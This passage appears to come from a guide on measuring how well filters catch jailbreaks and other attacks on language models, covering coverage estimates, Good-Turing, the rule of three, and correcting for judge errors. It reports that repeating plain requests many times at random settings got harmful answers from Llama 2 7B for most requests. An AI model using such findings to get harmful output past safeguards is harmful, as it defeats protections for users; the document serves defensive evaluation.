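A match also doesn't mean that the filter will stop the attack. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into a part for well-represented cases and a part for poorly represented ones. The same split works for missed attacks:

miss rate = coverage × miss rate on covered kinds + (1 − coverage) × miss rate on other kinds

If the synthetic set covers 90 per cent of real attacks, and the filter misses 2 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest, it misses 7.8 per cent overall. Perfect detection of the covered kinds would only lower this to 6 per cent, so this developer should work on the missing kinds first. The developer can use the 100 unmatched attacks to identify which kinds to generate.

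### Estimating kinds that nobody has seen

Matching can only identify missing kinds that appear in the log. The Good-Turing rule estimates how many attacks belong to kinds that the log lacks. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good reported on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among n attacks, then

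chance that the next attack is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose 40 kinds of attack appear exactly once in the 1,000 logged attacks. The estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is then 40 / 1,000, or 4 per cent. This is because if we took each logged attack in turn as the "next" one and compared it with the other 999, only those 40 would be of a new kind.

This 4 per cent shouldn't be subtracted from the 90 per cent coverage, because the synthetic set may already match some attacks of unseen kinds. The rule is more useful after the developer repairs the set by adding enough examples of every unmatched kind. Coverage measured on the same log then rises to 100 per cent, but only because the developer copied the missing kinds from that log. Suppose 30 of the 40 kinds that appear once in the log had no match before the repair. By the same reasoning, about 3 per cent of future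 attacks will belong to kinds that are in neither the log nor the original synthetic set, so coverage after the repair is about 97 per cent.

The margin of error can be wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for independent samples, under which the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √( ln(4/γ) / n )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 attacks and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee allows anything from zero to 20 per cent. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of kinds.

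The choice of categories matters even more. A developer who counted every paraphrase as a new kind could get an estimate near 100 per cent, while one who labelled everything "jailbreak" would get zero. When Pal and colleagues divided 14 activities in motion-sensor recordings into 44 and then 78 finer states, a larger share of the data fell into states with too few examples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups texts by wording, so it counts paraphrases separately and treats its Good-Turing figures as upper bounds.

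Another problem is that counting several labels per attack can inflate the estimate. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied software testing, where one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. Counting each piece as a separate discovery made the Good-Turing estimate much too high, and a tester who relied on it would have tested seven times longer than with their corrected method. Real jailbreaks often combine several tactics, so a developer who counts new tactics instead of attacks with at least one new tactic would probably also overestimate how much the attack set misses.

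Developers often recalculate the estimate as data arrives and stop once it looks low enough, so they are likely to stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. In a test on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent. Using a cheap, imperfect labeller for most of the labels cut the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The test covered ordinary failures, not attacks. The method also requires test cases drawn from the same mix as future use, or from one that differs in a known way.

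Applying Good-Turing to a generator's output, which is easier to get than a log, estimates the chance that the generator's next attack will use a new trick. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) made a similar estimate for fuzzers, programs that generate inputs to find software bugs. Such an estimate helps a developer decide whether to keep a generator running, but it doesn't measure how many of attackers' tricks the generator misses. A generator that has settled on five tricks will soon have produced each of them many times, so the estimate will be close to zero however many other tricks attackers use.

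### When no attack gets through

If a filter's true miss rate is p, the chance that it blocks all n independent attacks in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5 per cent for miss rates up to roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 attacks, the limit is about 1 per cent. A filter with that miss rate would block all 300 attacks 4.9 per cent of the time, but on a service that faces 10,000 attacks a day it would let through about 100. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

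The attacks have to be independent here too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that the prompts in one released set of jailbreaks all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. Its replacement set has 850 different requests. If a developer's 300 attacks are really ten attacks, each reworded 30 ways, and the filter treats all rewordings alike, the test has an effective sample of ten and can't rule out a miss rate of about 26 per cent.

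A result of zero may also mean that nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a trial that recorded no side effects. If the judge in a filter test recognises only 80 per cent of successful attacks, the upper limit on the success rate after 300 attacks with no recorded successes rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

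### When future attacks differ from logged ones

All four methods assume that future attacks will resemble those in the data. Holding out a source relaxes this assumption slightly, but the developer must still assume that the next new source will be about as unfamiliar as the one held out. Fomin warns that this test measures a fixed difference between datasets and doesn't show how a detector would perform against someone trying to evade it.

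Li and colleagues prove that, if the mix of attacks stays fixed, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure never rises as testing continues. But attackers who adapt change the mix. When a defender fixes the known failures, attackers who relied on them will look for other methods, so the chance of a new kind of failure can rise just after the fix.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, measured a similar effect in fuzzers that use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. Standard estimators put the remaining risk far too low, and a tester might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level they indicated. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that correct for this, but they could record every input the fuzzer tried. A defender rarely has such a complete record of human attackers' attempts. Testing on later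 attacks, as Piet and colleagues did with jailbreaks, shows how fast the mix of attacks has changed in the past, but only among attacks that somebody logged.

Observation bias affects the estimates even if attackers never change. If a log contains 900 attacks that match the synthetic set and 100 that don't, measured coverage is 90 per cent. But if the defender notices 90 per cent of matching attacks and only 30 per cent of the others, those entries represent about 1,000 matching attacks and 333 others, so true coverage is about 75 per cent. Nobody knows the two detection rates exactly, but a developer can repeat the calculation with several plausible values to see how much the estimate could change.

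Drug regulators face the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

Comparing the attacks found by two separate methods can reveal part of what is missing. Suppose a filter finds 600 attacks, users report 200, and 120 appear on both lists. The filter caught 60 per cent of the attacks that users reported, so its 600 are probably about 60 per cent of the total. That puts the total at about 1,000, of which 320 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. But the calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Filters and users both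 tend to catch crude attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Subtle attacks that neither would catch could be missing from the estimate.

### Comparing two success rates

Suppose 2 per cent of synthetic attacks get past a filter and 10 per cent of logged attacks do. The difference might mean that the generator misses the harder kinds, or only that the developer measured the two rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. That requires fixing several things in advance:

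- what counts as success
- the mix of harmful goals that the attacks pursue
- the conditions, including the attacker's access and the target's settings
- how many attempts each goal gets, and how the attempts combine into one result

A plain request can look like a strong jailbreak if it is tried enough times. In one published comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, with about 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the 160 original requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The judges weren't identical, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition could explain most of the best method's apparent power. A developer introduces the same bias by comparing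 single synthetic attempts with a log that records only each attacker's final, successful attempt.

The goals need checking as well. The published comparison included a category of ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break the rules if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

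Judges' errors change a measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Rearranging gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example, two equally vulnerable systems had measured rates of 60 and 46 per cent. The judge's TPR and FPR were 90 and 30 per cent on the first system and 76 and 16 per cent on the second. The corrected rates are (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which both equal 50 per cent. To use the correction, the developer needs a reliably labelled sample of answers from each system, because one overall accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough.

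The correction matters most when attacks rarely work. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, a judge with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent will label about 5.9 per cent of attempts as successes. Most of those would be false positives, and a small change in the judge's error rates could hide a real difference between synthetic and logged attacks.

### Choosing a method for the decision

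A developer choosing between two detectors should test them on whole sources held out of training, because ordinary cross-validation may favour the detector that is better at recognising which dataset an example came from. This doesn't require a log of real attacks. To choose between two generators, the developer should retrain the detector on each one's output and test it on human attacks.

Matching is the best guide to what to generate next, since it produces a list of missing kinds. Good-Turing is useful for deciding whether to collect and label more real attacks. If the estimate is still 4 per cent after 1,000 attacks, another 1,000 will probably reveal more kinds. An estimate of 0.1 per cent suggests that the money would be better spent elsewhere, such as on looking for attacks that the log can't record.

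The rule of three is useful for deciding whether to release a filter when the developer can tolerate some known rate of misses, as with spam. It is much less useful when a single miss could be catastrophic. Showing that a filter misses fewer than one attack in a million would take about three million independent attacks without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage. When a miss could be catastrophic, the developer also needs skilled people who keep attacking the current version of the filter, and further safeguards that limit the harm when an attack gets through.
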